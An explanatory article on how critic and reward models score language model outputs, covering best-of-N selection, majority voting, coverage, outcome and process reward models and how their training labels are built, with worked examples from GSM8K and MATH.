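# Numerical Scores from Critic Models for Choosing Among Language Model Outputs

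## What a critic score is and how it is used

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, and it can give different answers to the same question. A critic model takes a question and one of those answers and returns a single number for how good the answer is, or how likely it is to be correct. Developers use these scores to pick one answer out of many, and to decide which of several unfinished answers the language model should continue.

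Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one of them Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many each person eats. Suppose a language model writes three solutions and a critic scores each one between 0 and 1. (The problem is real; the solutions and scores are hypothetical.)

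| Solution | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | 6 | 0.94 |
| B | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96 cookies; 96 ÷ 4 = 24 | 24 | 0.35 |
| C | 2 × 12 = 24 cookies in a batch; one batch each | 24 | 0.08 |

The system returns solution A because it has the highest score, 0.94, and its answer, 6, is correct. Nobody had to work out why B and C are wrong. Only the order of the scores mattered, so the system would have made the same choice if they had been 0.60, 0.59 and 0.01.

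### Where the candidates come from

The model that writes the solutions is the generator, and each solution is a candidate. A generator works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called the temperature governs how the program picks among them. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At a temperature T above 0 it draws a token at random, with chances proportional to p^(1/T), where p is the model's probability for that token. Halving the temperature therefore squares the odds between any two tokens, which makes the output more predictable. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature 0 when the model generated one solution per problem and 0.7 when it generated a hundred. Greedy decoding would have produced the same solution all hundred times.

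The candidates in the table contain chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the generator writes a series of short intermediate sentences before giving an answer, often because the prompt contains a few worked examples in that style. These sentences help the generator a good deal. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to state the final answer directly, its success rate fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The intermediate sentences also give a critic more to evaluate than a bare "24".

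Each line of working counts as a reasoning step, and the question together with the steps written so far is a prefix. Candidates A and B share a prefix up to the 96 cookies and diverge at the third step. The boundaries between steps are partly a convention. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list this ambiguity as one difficulty in training critics that score steps.

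### Numbers and words as feedback

Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, surveyed methods for catching and repairing a model's mistakes without a human in the loop, and their vocabulary is a convenient one. They describe three parts. A language model maps an input x to an output y. A critic maps the pair (x, y) to some feedback, where y may be a complete output or a partial one. A refine model then uses the feedback to repair the output, or to change the language model that produced it. When the feedback is a number, the critic is a function

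C : X × Y → ℝ

from pairs of question and output to the real numbers, and its value is a scalar score. Liu and colleagues give almost the same definition two years later, except that they let the critic also see extra material such as a reference answer. The names vary more than the idea does: as Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, notes, people also call such a model a reward model, a verifier or an evaluator.

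The survey by Pan and colleagues classifies methods by what kind of error they correct, how they correct it, where the feedback comes from, what form it takes and when it is used. Feedback can come from the generator itself or from an outside source, such as a program that runs the code, an encyclopedia or a separately trained critic (the next section explains how developers train one). It can be used during training, during generation or after the output is complete. The form matters most here, and Pan and colleagues distinguish between scalar values and natural language.

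Candidate B's score of 0.35 indicates only that the solution is doubtful, so the obvious response is to discard it and try another. A written comment might read, "The third step divides by the number of batches; it should divide by the number of people." A person or a refine model could use that comment to quickly fix the solution. The survey gives similarly useful examples of written feedback, such as a suggestion to remove an unsourced claim from a draft or an explanation of what a piece of code does.

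Numerical scores are still more common than written critiques. Wu attributes this to their simplicity and compatibility with existing training algorithms, but lists sparsity and poor interpretability as drawbacks. According to Wu, written critiques contain more information but may need further processing before an algorithm can use them. The distinction between the two formats is also less clear than it was in 2023. Liu and colleagues describe critics that write an assessment before producing a score, and argue that the final output must be numerical for other parts of a system to use it efficiently.

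### Ranking and guiding

The simpler use of a score is the one in the cookie example. The generator writes N complete candidates, the critic scores each, and the system returns

y* = the candidate yᵢ with the largest C(x, yᵢ).

This is called best-of-N, and Cobbe and colleagues did it with N = 100. Pan and colleagues call the general strategy generate-then-rank. One of their examples is Self-Verification, a method by Weng and colleagues that scores outputs using the generator's own consistency checks.

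The other use applies the critic before a solution is finished. The generator proposes one or more next steps, the critic scores each, and a search procedure decides which of them to build on. In the survey's notation, the score for step t is C(x, o₁…oₜ₋₁, oₜ), where the o's are reasoning steps, so the critic's input includes both the earlier steps and the proposed one. Suppose the generator has reached the 96 cookies and proposes both "96 ÷ 16" and "96 ÷ 4". If the critic returns 0.95 for the first and 0.10 for the second, the search can drop the second before the generator continues from it. Pan and colleagues call this feedback-guided decoding. Their example is a method by Xie and colleagues that uses stochastic beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions each round, selecting them at random but favoring those with higher scores.

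Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, but a random draw also depends on the gaps between them, so the gaps have to be accurate too. Steps scored 0.60 and 0.59 have nearly equal chances of being kept, while a step scored 0.95 is very likely to be kept over one scored 0.10.

The same scores also serve as rewards when developers train a generator by reinforcement learning.

### Majority vote and coverage

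A result such as "the critic reached 70%" means little without majority vote and coverage for comparison. Majority vote gives the accuracy without a critic, and coverage gives the accuracy that the best possible critic could reach with the same candidates.

Majority vote uses no critic. It returns the most common final answer among the candidates, which is the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where each term is 1 if candidate i reached answer a and 0 otherwise. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it under the name self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. In their example, a question about income from selling eggs, two of three sampled solutions reach $18 and the third is wrong, so the vote returns $18. They hypothesised that sound reasoning tends to reach the same answer even by different routes, whereas mistakes lead to different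 answers. With Google's PaLM-540B, a vote over 40 samples raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

Voting can fail when different mistakes lead to the same answer. In the cookie example, two samples made different errors but both reached 24, so the vote chose 24 by two to one, while the critic chose 6. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports how voting performed when correct samples were in the majority and when they were in the minority. When they were in the majority, voting chose a correct answer 99.1% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, and 99.7% of the time on GSM8K, which leaves a critic little room to improve. When they were in the minority, voting did no better than a random pick, and these are the problems where a critic is useful. On Countdown puzzles whose samples included both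 right and wrong answers, the paper's scoring model cut the selection error from the vote's 24.7% to 3.1%.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays on the same subject will almost never match word for word. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers.

The generator already computes probabilities for its own solutions, but these are a poor substitute for a critic's scores. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM-540B gave to the whole solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1%, slightly below the plain vote. The adjusted probabilities were all close together, so they barely distinguished right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers thought this partly explained why others had trained separate models to judge solutions.

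Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. For example, if four problems have three candidates each, and the numbers of correct candidates are 3, 2, 1 and 0, coverage is 75%. If the two wrong candidates on the third problem give the same answer, majority vote gets only the first two problems right, or 50%. A perfect critic would also choose the one correct candidate on the third problem and reach 75%. No method of choosing can do better, because the fourth problem has no correct candidate.

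Coverage rises quickly with more samples. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of N samples is correct as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where each sample is independently correct with probability p. A generator that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 tries. In experiments p is unknown, so Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimate coverage from a finite pool. If c of N samples are correct, a random subset of k contains a correct one with probability 1 − (N−c choose k)/(N choose k), and they average this over problems. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, the probability is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

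The same researchers drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 problems from MATH, which is harder than GSM8K. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest gain in accuracy from majority voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%. These results come from one small model and one off-the-shelf critic in 2024, but the gap has not closed since. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), pools of 16 candidates contained the right answer for 79.03% of the 186 problems that greedy decoding had missed. With each of the three generators compared, both voting and a trained scorer failed to select the right answer for a substantial share of the problems where the pool contained it.

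"Correct" in all these figures means that the final answer matches the one on record, and some recorded answers are wrong. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues print is about sodas at a party. The guests drink 5 + 9 + 8 sodas, but the printed solution adds 5 + 9 + 8 + 3 and so leaves 11 sodas instead of 14. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of problems have serious errors. In the set used by Brown and colleagues, the only GSM8K problem that a larger Llama model failed in all 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer on record. A solution can also reach the matching answer through bad reasoning, though perhaps not often. Of 105 solutions with matching answers that Brown and colleagues read by hand, over 90% followed valid steps.

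### Two claims about scores

Pan and colleagues claim that numerical feedback fits easily into training and decoding. This is hard to dispute, since any list of numbers can be sorted or converted to probabilities. But scores that are easy to use are not necessarily reliable. Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled output is correct, exceeds the share for which selection picks a correct output, and this gap suggests that the scores have often been unreliable.

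The survey's second claim is that a score often lacks the detail a model needs to correct its output. The survey states this in one sentence and cites no experiment. Research on whether scores can locate errors has tested the claim, and a later section covers that research.

The survey also lists three weaknesses of critics that score only whole outputs. The score doesn't show where an error lies, long outputs are harder to assess than short ones, and the score comes too late to guide the generator, which must finish the entire solution before it gets any feedback on its first step.

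The first of these weaknesses is separate from the claim about information, though the two are easily confused. One concerns the use of a number in place of words, and the other concerns the use of a single number for the whole solution. Scores of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.10 for the three steps of candidate B would locate the faulty division without any explanation, but they would not show what the division should have been. So if step scores are accurate, they resolve much of the complaint about location but not the complaint about repair.

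Guided decoding depends on an accurate step-level critic, which Pan and colleagues call the hardest part of the method to obtain. They doubt that every task allows one, since a summary, for example, may be impossible to judge properly until it is complete.

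## How a trained critic scores a complete answer

A critic that scores only complete answers is relatively easy to train, because nobody has to judge the reasoning. A program compares each candidate's final answer with the known correct answer and labels the whole candidate right or wrong. A critic trained on these labels is called an outcome reward model. Cobbe and colleagues described how to build one in 2021, and later developers have mostly used variations of their method.

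### The 2021 recipe

The researchers used GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models, mainly in two sizes with 6 billion (6B) and 175 billion (175B) parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. They split GSM8K into about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems.

1. They trained a model on the training problems and their written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data. This model was the generator.
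2. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one 1 if its final answer matched the record and 0 if it did not.
3. They trained a second model, the critic, for one epoch on the labelled solutions.

The second step turns 7,500 problems into about 750,000 labelled solutions. At test time the system used best-of-N with 100 candidates.

Training the generator for more than two epochs kept improving its accuracy on a single try, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. An overtrained generator is overconfident, so its samples explore fewer approaches. That hurts the critic, which needs varied solutions to learn from and choose between.

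### From a logit to a score

At each position in a text, a language model computes a raw number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the critic and computed the score from that token's logit z:

score = g · z + b

This output head adds only two parameters, the gain g and the bias b, which are learned along with the rest of the model. The other logits can still be used to predict text.

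Training minimises a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from their targets. Here the loss was the squared error (s − y)², where s is the score and y is the label, 0 or 1. Suppose the critic cannot tell a group of solutions apart, and 70% of them are right. If it gives them all the score s, its average loss is 0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s², which is smallest at s = 0.7. Minimising the loss therefore moves each score towards the probability that the solution is correct. Cross-entropy, −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)], also has its lowest average at s = 0.7. Cobbe and colleagues found that switching to it made a negligible difference, and Liu and colleagues describe it as the common choice in 2025.

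The critic was also trained to keep predicting the next token of written solutions, as the generator does, and the researchers added the two losses together. This made the critic better, presumably because a model that knows how solutions usually read can better tell correct ones from incorrect ones. Starting the critic as a copy of the generator instead of as plain GPT-3 brought another small gain, which the researchers explain the same way.

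### Scoring after every token

By default, this critic gave a score after every token of the solution, and training compared each score with the same final label. A score partway through therefore estimates the chance that a solution beginning this way will end in the right answer. If 60 of the 100 sampled solutions to the cookie problem from the previous section are right, the most accurate score before the first step is 0.60. If 64 of the samples reach 96 cookies and 58 of those end in the right answer, the most accurate score at that point is 0.91. After "96 ÷ 4", it is close to zero.

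A critic can instead score once, after the last token. This is an easier task, and a critic trained this way learned faster at first. But it soon began to overfit, improving on the training problems but not on new ones. The critic that scored every token performed better in the end and was still improving late in training.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that scoring every token encourages the critic to judge the reasoning instead of memorising the final answer. All the correct solutions to a training problem end in the same number, so a critic that scores only complete solutions can do well by memorising that number. A critic that scores every token must also score partial solutions, which usually don't contain the final answer yet.

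Dropout, which disables a random part of the network (20% in these experiments) at each training step, also reduces overfitting. With dropout, the critic that scored each solution once did about as well as the one that scored every token. This suggests that scoring every token helped mostly by reducing overfitting, and a developer who wants only one score per solution can use dropout as a simpler way to do that.

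### What the critic added

On the full training set, a 6B generator with a 6B critic slightly outperformed a 175B model that gave a single answer. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain with making the model 30 times larger. But the 6B generator had to write 100 solutions per problem. If the compute needed to write a solution is roughly proportional to model size, those 100 solutions took more than three times as much compute as one solution from the 175B model, before any scoring.

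With few training problems, the critic overfitted to the correct answers before it had learned much about correct reasoning, and it didn't help. The 175B critics needed fewer training problems than the 6B critics to become useful.

The researchers also varied the sizes of the generator and the critic separately. A large generator with a small critic did much better than a small generator with a large critic. They took this as a sign that the critic often relies on fairly coarse cues and does not check the solution thoroughly. Another, simpler explanation is that a large generator gives the critic more correct candidates to choose from.

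These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), from Qualcomm AI Research, reports that a model intended for devices with limited memory reached 95% accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from the harder MATH collection. But critics have remained useful as generators have improved. *GenSelect* (2025) cites two later studies in which newer outcome reward models still raised accuracy.

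### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer mislabels some solutions. A solution to the cookie problem could divide the 24 cookies in one batch by the four batches. That makes no sense, but it gives the correct answer, 6, so the solution gets the label 1. Training then penalises the critic for giving it a low score. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, a blind guess gets the label 1 a tenth of the time.

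A critic does not necessarily reproduce these errors in the labels. Cobbe and colleagues show a solution that reached the right answer through a faulty explanation and got a low score. The label marked the solution correct, but the researchers considered the low score right. They picked the example by hand, so it shows only that a critic can avoid such an error.

Estimates of the problem's frequency vary. The hand check by Brown and colleagues, described earlier, found few such solutions. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined ProcessBench, a collection of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the wrong steps. In 15.3% of cases, the solution contained a wrong step but still reached the right answer. ProcessBench includes olympiad problems, which are much harder than those in GSM8K. Lee and colleagues regard these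 solutions as having recovered from an earlier mistake, and a label of 1 seems fair for a solution that corrects its own error.

A critic trained on final answers may ignore the reasoning altogether. The survey by Liu and colleagues mentions earlier work in which scores depended only on the final answer. To test whether critics had only memorised answers, Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each solution and replaced all the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The critics' accuracy fell considerably, and it fell further for 7B critics than for 1.5B ones, so these critics did use the earlier steps. However, a solution full of unrelated steps is much easier to spot than one with a single subtle error.

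### Training on pairs

For many tasks there is no answer on record. Nobody can look up the correct essay on a topic, but a reader can say which of two essays is better, and developers can train a critic on such preferences. The usual method is based on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the preferred answer has the score s⁺ and the other has s⁻, the model gives the probability of that preference as

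σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

and the loss is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻). Although training uses pairs, the finished critic reads one answer at a time and returns one score.

Only the difference between the two scores appears in the loss. The table shows hypothetical scores from two critics for the three cookie solutions.

| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A (correct) | 2.0 | 102.0 |
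| Score of B (wrong) | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| Score of C (wrong) | −1.0 | 99.0 |
| Predicted chance that A is preferred to B | 82% | 82% |
| Predicted chance that A is preferred to C | 95% | 95% |

The loss on the pair A and B is 0.20 for both critics, so training gives no reason to favour one over the other. Both would also choose A in best-of-N. A single score, such as 2.0 or 102.0, means nothing by itself, but the gap between two scores does. A gap of 1.5 corresponds to an 82% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and doubling every score would raise that to 95%.

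The type of critic matters when a system has to decide whether any of the candidates is good enough. An outcome reward model's score of 0.94 estimates a 94% chance that the solution is correct, so a developer can reject everything below a cutoff such as 0.5. A Bradley-Terry critic's scores have no natural cutoff, and the best of three wrong solutions could score 102. Its scores for different questions are not comparable either. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same question, so the critic could add 5 to every score on one question and 50 to every score on another without changing its loss.

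Many general-purpose critics are trained on preference pairs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives the example of Skywork Reward, which was trained on curated pairs. The survey contrasts it with Nemotron Reward, which predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.

### Learning from the generator's mistakes

Pairs can also come from checking answers, with a correct solution preferred to an incorrect one. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built a critic this way in *V-STaR*. Earlier methods improved a generator by training it on its own correct solutions and discarded the incorrect ones. V-STaR also uses the incorrect ones when training the critic.

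The method ran for three rounds. In each round the generator wrote 16 solutions to every training problem, and a program checked the final answers, or ran test cases if the task was to write code. The correct solutions went into the training data for the next generator, and all the solutions, correct and incorrect, went into the critic's data. If 10 of the 16 solutions to a problem are correct and 6 are not, they can form 60 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution.

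The critic has no scalar head. It is a language model, and the researchers trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which puts the following quantity in place of the score in the Bradley-Terry loss:

r(x, y) = β · log [V(y | x) / G(y | x)]

V(y | x) is the probability that the critic assigns to the text of solution y for problem x. G(y | x) is the probability that the model assigned to the same text before it was trained as a critic, and β is a constant. Training makes correct solutions more probable under V and incorrect ones less probable. At test time, the system ranks candidates by V(y | x). Training on pairs makes these probabilities useful for ranking, unlike a generator's own probabilities, but the critic became worse at solving problems itself after a small number of training updates.

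Hosseini and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 models of 7B and 13B. It scored 6 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier self-improvement and critic-based methods in mathematics, and 4 to 12 points higher in coding. On a set of short Python tasks, the critic gained more from successive rounds than the generator did, and a fourth round added only 0.3 points.

They also trained a critic in the style of Cobbe and colleagues on the same data. On GSM8K, it could not use more than four candidates effectively, and the pair-trained critic did better. They trained both critics with LoRA, which takes less compute because it leaves the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Cobbe and colleagues did not use LoRA, and their critic benefited from 100 candidates. The comparison therefore favours training on pairs when a developer uses LoRA, but it doesn't show whether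 pairs are better with full training.

### Scoring a software agent's finished run

In software, running tests takes the place of checking a final answer. A software agent is a language model that reads a bug report, searches the code, edits files and runs tests, often over dozens of steps. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-TRACE* that a pass or fail at the end gives the same reward to a tidy repair and to a wasteful one that happens to work. The tests can also be wrong, which is the software version of label noise. Some pass on one run and fail on the next, and some accept a patch that doesn't fix the problem.

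Their critic scores the finished run against a rubric written for the particular bug. The criteria cover which files and functions the agent should deal with, what kind of change it should make, whether it avoids repeating useless checks, and whether it keeps to a reasonable number of steps. The score is a weighted sum,

s = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + w_K q_K,

where each q, between 0 and 1, measures how well the run meets one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. For example, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and ratings of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, a run scores 0.75. Han and colleagues call this a process reward model because the criteria concern how the agent worked, but in training it gives one score to a whole run.

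The critic learns from pairs of runs, using the same loss as a Bradley-Terry critic. In some pairs, one run passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both runs were plausible, and the language model MiniMax 2.5 judged which was better under the rubric. MiniMax 2.5 also wrote the rubrics used to train the rubric generator, so the scores partly reflect that model's criteria for good work.

The researchers used the scores to compute rewards for training the agent. A failed run with score s gets the reward (1 − γ)s, and a successful run gets γ + (1 − γ)s, where γ is a constant between ½ and 1. A failed run therefore never gets more than a successful one, however well it does on the rubric. With γ = 0.7, failed runs get between 0 and 0.3 and successful runs between 0.7 and 1. The training method then compares each reward with the average for other attempts at the same bug. This suits a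 critic trained on pairs, because a constant added to all its scores would cancel out.

Han and colleagues compared this reward with a plain pass-or-fail reward on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With this reward, a 30B model resolved 63.5% of the issues instead of 61.1%, and a 4B model resolved 38.9% instead of 36.2%. Both used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. The gains are modest, at 12 to 14 issues out of 500, and they measure the critic only indirectly, through the agent it helped to train.

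### How developers build these critics now

Recent critics still resemble the 2021 design, though their output layers differ. According to Liu and colleagues, developers generally replace the part of a language model that predicts tokens with a linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* instead keeps the generator intact and adds a linear layer beside the usual output, followed by a function that converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. After each solution, the system appends a short question about whether it is correct, which the researchers found more reliable than using the layer alone. Because the same model writes and scores the solutions, the device doesn't have to store a second one, and the critic can reuse computations from writing the solution.

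Other critics answer in words that a program can convert to a score. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* describes 7B and 32B critics trained for one epoch on 31,701 labelled candidates to output a single token, Yes or No. Their instructions define Yes as a match between the final number and the recorded answer, so the label doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is valid. *ReSI-Math* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a critic that outputs 1 or 0, with a reward when the output matches a hidden label.

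The critic in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* takes the question and the proposed answer as input, and the score is the average log-probability per token that it assigns to the reasoning between them. Like V-STaR, this method uses the probability of a text as a score, but its critic receives the answer before the reasoning.

### How researchers test them

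One kind of test pairs a good answer with a bad one and counts how often the critic scores the good one higher. RewardBench does this for chat, reasoning and safety, and RM-Bench checks whether small errors and differences in style affect the scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on such tests poorly predicts how useful a critic will be in practice, and they recommend measures closer to real use, such as best-of-N.

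A critic can order nearly all pairs of solutions correctly and still select a wrong one. Suppose it scores 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to a problem, and places every right solution above every wrong one, except for one wrong solution that gets the highest score. It has correctly ordered 2,450 of the 2,500 pairs of a right and a wrong solution, or 98%. But best-of-100 returns the wrong solution, because it picks the one with the highest score.

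Measuring best-of-N accuracy by drawing new samples each time is slow and noisy. Hosseini and colleagues give a formula that uses a single pool of N candidates, ranked from the highest score to the lowest:

best-of-k = Σᵢ (N−i−1 choose k−1) · αᵢ / (N choose k)

Here i is a candidate's rank, starting from 0 for the highest score, and αᵢ is 1 if that candidate is correct and 0 if not. Each term counts the groups of k candidates in which candidate i has the highest score. Suppose k is 2 and four candidates, ranked from highest to lowest score, are wrong, right, right and wrong. The second candidate has the highest score in two of the six possible pairs and the third in one, so best-of-2 accuracy is 3/6, or 50%.

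*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) is typical of current practice. It reports best-of-N accuracy on MATH500 for six generators, averaged over five values of N from 8 to 128. Adding outcome (final-answer) labels to the training of an existing critic, CRM, raised its average accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%, so these labels can help even alongside other training signals.

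A controlled comparison by Lee and colleagues gave less favourable results in mathematics, where a 1.5B critic trained only on outcomes chose worse answers than majority vote did, and critics trained on individual steps did better. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, the outcome-trained critic did about as well as the step-trained one. Its accuracy depended heavily on broad training data and dropped considerably when the researchers trained a separate critic for each subject. Liu and colleagues similarly report that the performance of most critics that output only a number can fall sharply when the subject, the difficulty or even the format of the solutions changes.

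## How a critic scores each reasoning step

A process reward model is a critic that scores every reasoning step, so one bad step can get a low score while the steps around it get high ones. Researchers use the name both for critics that estimate whether a step is correct and for critics that estimate how likely the prefix (the question and the steps so far) is to end in a correct answer. The second kind are usually called value models. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1 attached to a step. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out the double usage in a footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*.

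### Correct steps and promising prefixes

For a question x and steps s₁, …, sₜ, the value of the prefix is

qₜ = P(final answer is correct | x, s₁, …, sₜ).

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) describes correctness as a backward-looking judgment about the steps already written, and value as a forward-looking one about the steps still to come. The two usually agree, but not always. The table gives four steps that a generator might write in the cookie problem after reaching 96 cookies, with hypothetical values.

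| Next step | Correct? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 96 ÷ 16 = 6 | Yes | 0.99 |
| Each batch has 24 cookies | Yes | 0.55 |
| 96 ÷ 16 = 8 | No | 0.75 |
| 96 ÷ 4 = 24, so each person eats 24 | No | 0.03 |

The remark about batches is true but useless, and it makes the generator more likely to give 24 as its answer. "96 ÷ 16 = 8" is false, but this generator often checks a division by multiplying back, which would expose the error. A value model would therefore give the faulty division a higher score than the remark about batches, while a critic that judges correctness would do the opposite.

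Real solutions can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example about a man who uses six face masks a day. To find the number for two days, the generator wrote, nonsensically, that there are "2 days in a day", then multiplied 6 by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

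On very hard problems, by contrast, a correct step can have a low value. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) includes a trigonometry problem that the generator solved in 0.1% of attempts. One successful solution begins by correctly noting that 100° is not a special angle. Nearly all of the difficulty still lies ahead, so the value of this step is unlikely to be much above 0.001.

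A prefix's value also depends on the generator that completes the solution. A better generator would raise the value of almost every prefix in the table, but the wrong steps would still be wrong.

### Labels from people

The most direct way to train a process reward model is to have people label the steps. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a generated solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained incorrect information, or if nobody could reach the correct solution without undoing it. The definition therefore mixes the two quantities, whether the step is true and whether it can still lead to the correct solution. Every step before the mistake was labeled "correct", and the mistake and everything after it "incorrect". After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 9,856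 step labels across 1,560 solutions.

There were too few step labels to train a critic from scratch, so the researchers built the process reward model by further training an outcome reward model on them. At test time the generator wrote 96 candidates per problem, and the system chose the final answer whose candidates had the highest total score. Majority vote got 22.3% of the final answers wrong, the outcome reward model 14.8% and the process reward model 14.1%. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 11.4%, 4.4% and 3.5% respectively. The two critics are too close to rank on this measure, because the figures moved by several points depending on whether one annotator or both had to find an error.

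Uesato and colleagues also found that the outcome reward model's predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the final-answer labels it had learned from (77%). The pattern held even for the last step alone. They suspect that recognising sound steps is easier than working out the answer, and warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers.

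Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, since that might have biased them towards one method. They marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step was correct, reasonable and moved the solution forward, while a neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress. A critic trained on these labels could have penalised steps that made no progress, but the researchers counted neutral as positive when scoring because this worked slightly better. The critic therefore judged only whether each step was correct.

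For most of the project, the researchers showed annotators the solutions that had the wrong final answer but the highest scores from the current critic. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the critic had missed, so it was more useful for training than a solution with a glaring error. Annotators stopped labelling a solution at the first negative step. Small-scale experiments suggested that each label on solutions selected this way was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones.

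Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems into their training data and kept the other 500 as a test set, now known as MATH500.

### Labels from sampled completions

In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) replaced expensive human marking with sampling. They cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model (the completer) finish it several times, and checked how many of the endings reached the known answer. The step's soft label is the fraction that did, and its hard label is 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

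Suppose the completer starts from the 96 cookies and writes eight endings, and six of them are right. The soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The standard error of the soft label is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 8) ≈ 0.15,

and a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from about 0.41 to 0.93. Eight completions can tell a hopeless prefix from a good one, but not a fair prefix from a good one. Halving the standard error would take 32 completions for this one step.

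Hard labels avoid some of this noise but introduce other errors. If a step is correct but the completer solves the problem only 10% of the time, all eight endings fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step gets the label 0. If a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 20% of the time, at least one of eight endings succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, and the step gets the label 1. With four endings, the chance of the second error falls to 59%.

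This probably explains why hard labels agreed less with human labels when Peiyi Wang and colleagues used more than four completions per step. On 160 GSM8K steps that they labelled by hand, agreement was 86% with four completions. The soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones as the number of completions grew. But critics trained on either kind performed about equally well, so the researchers used hard labels, which are simpler to train on. Their final training data covered about 170,000 solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH, with eight completions per step.

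Completing every prefix of every solution takes a lot of computing. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the work with OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first error by binary search. It starts by testing the prefix that ends halfway through the solution. If any completion succeeds, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. In the paper's example, a quarter of the completions succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. For a solution with eight steps and eight completions per test, the search needs 24 completions instead of 64.

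The search is reliable only if no completion recovers from a mistake. If the completer corrects an error in step 3, the test after step 4 succeeds and the search moves past the real error. Stronger completers are more likely to make such corrections, so they are worse at locating mistakes even though they estimate value better.

OmegaPRM stores its completions in a tree and reuses them for later searches. It prioritizes completions that reached a wrong answer from a promising prefix, similar to how Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for annotators. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million labels this way. With the resulting critic and a score-weighted vote, Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, though this gain combines the effects of the critic and the vote.

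### Value models trained on final answers

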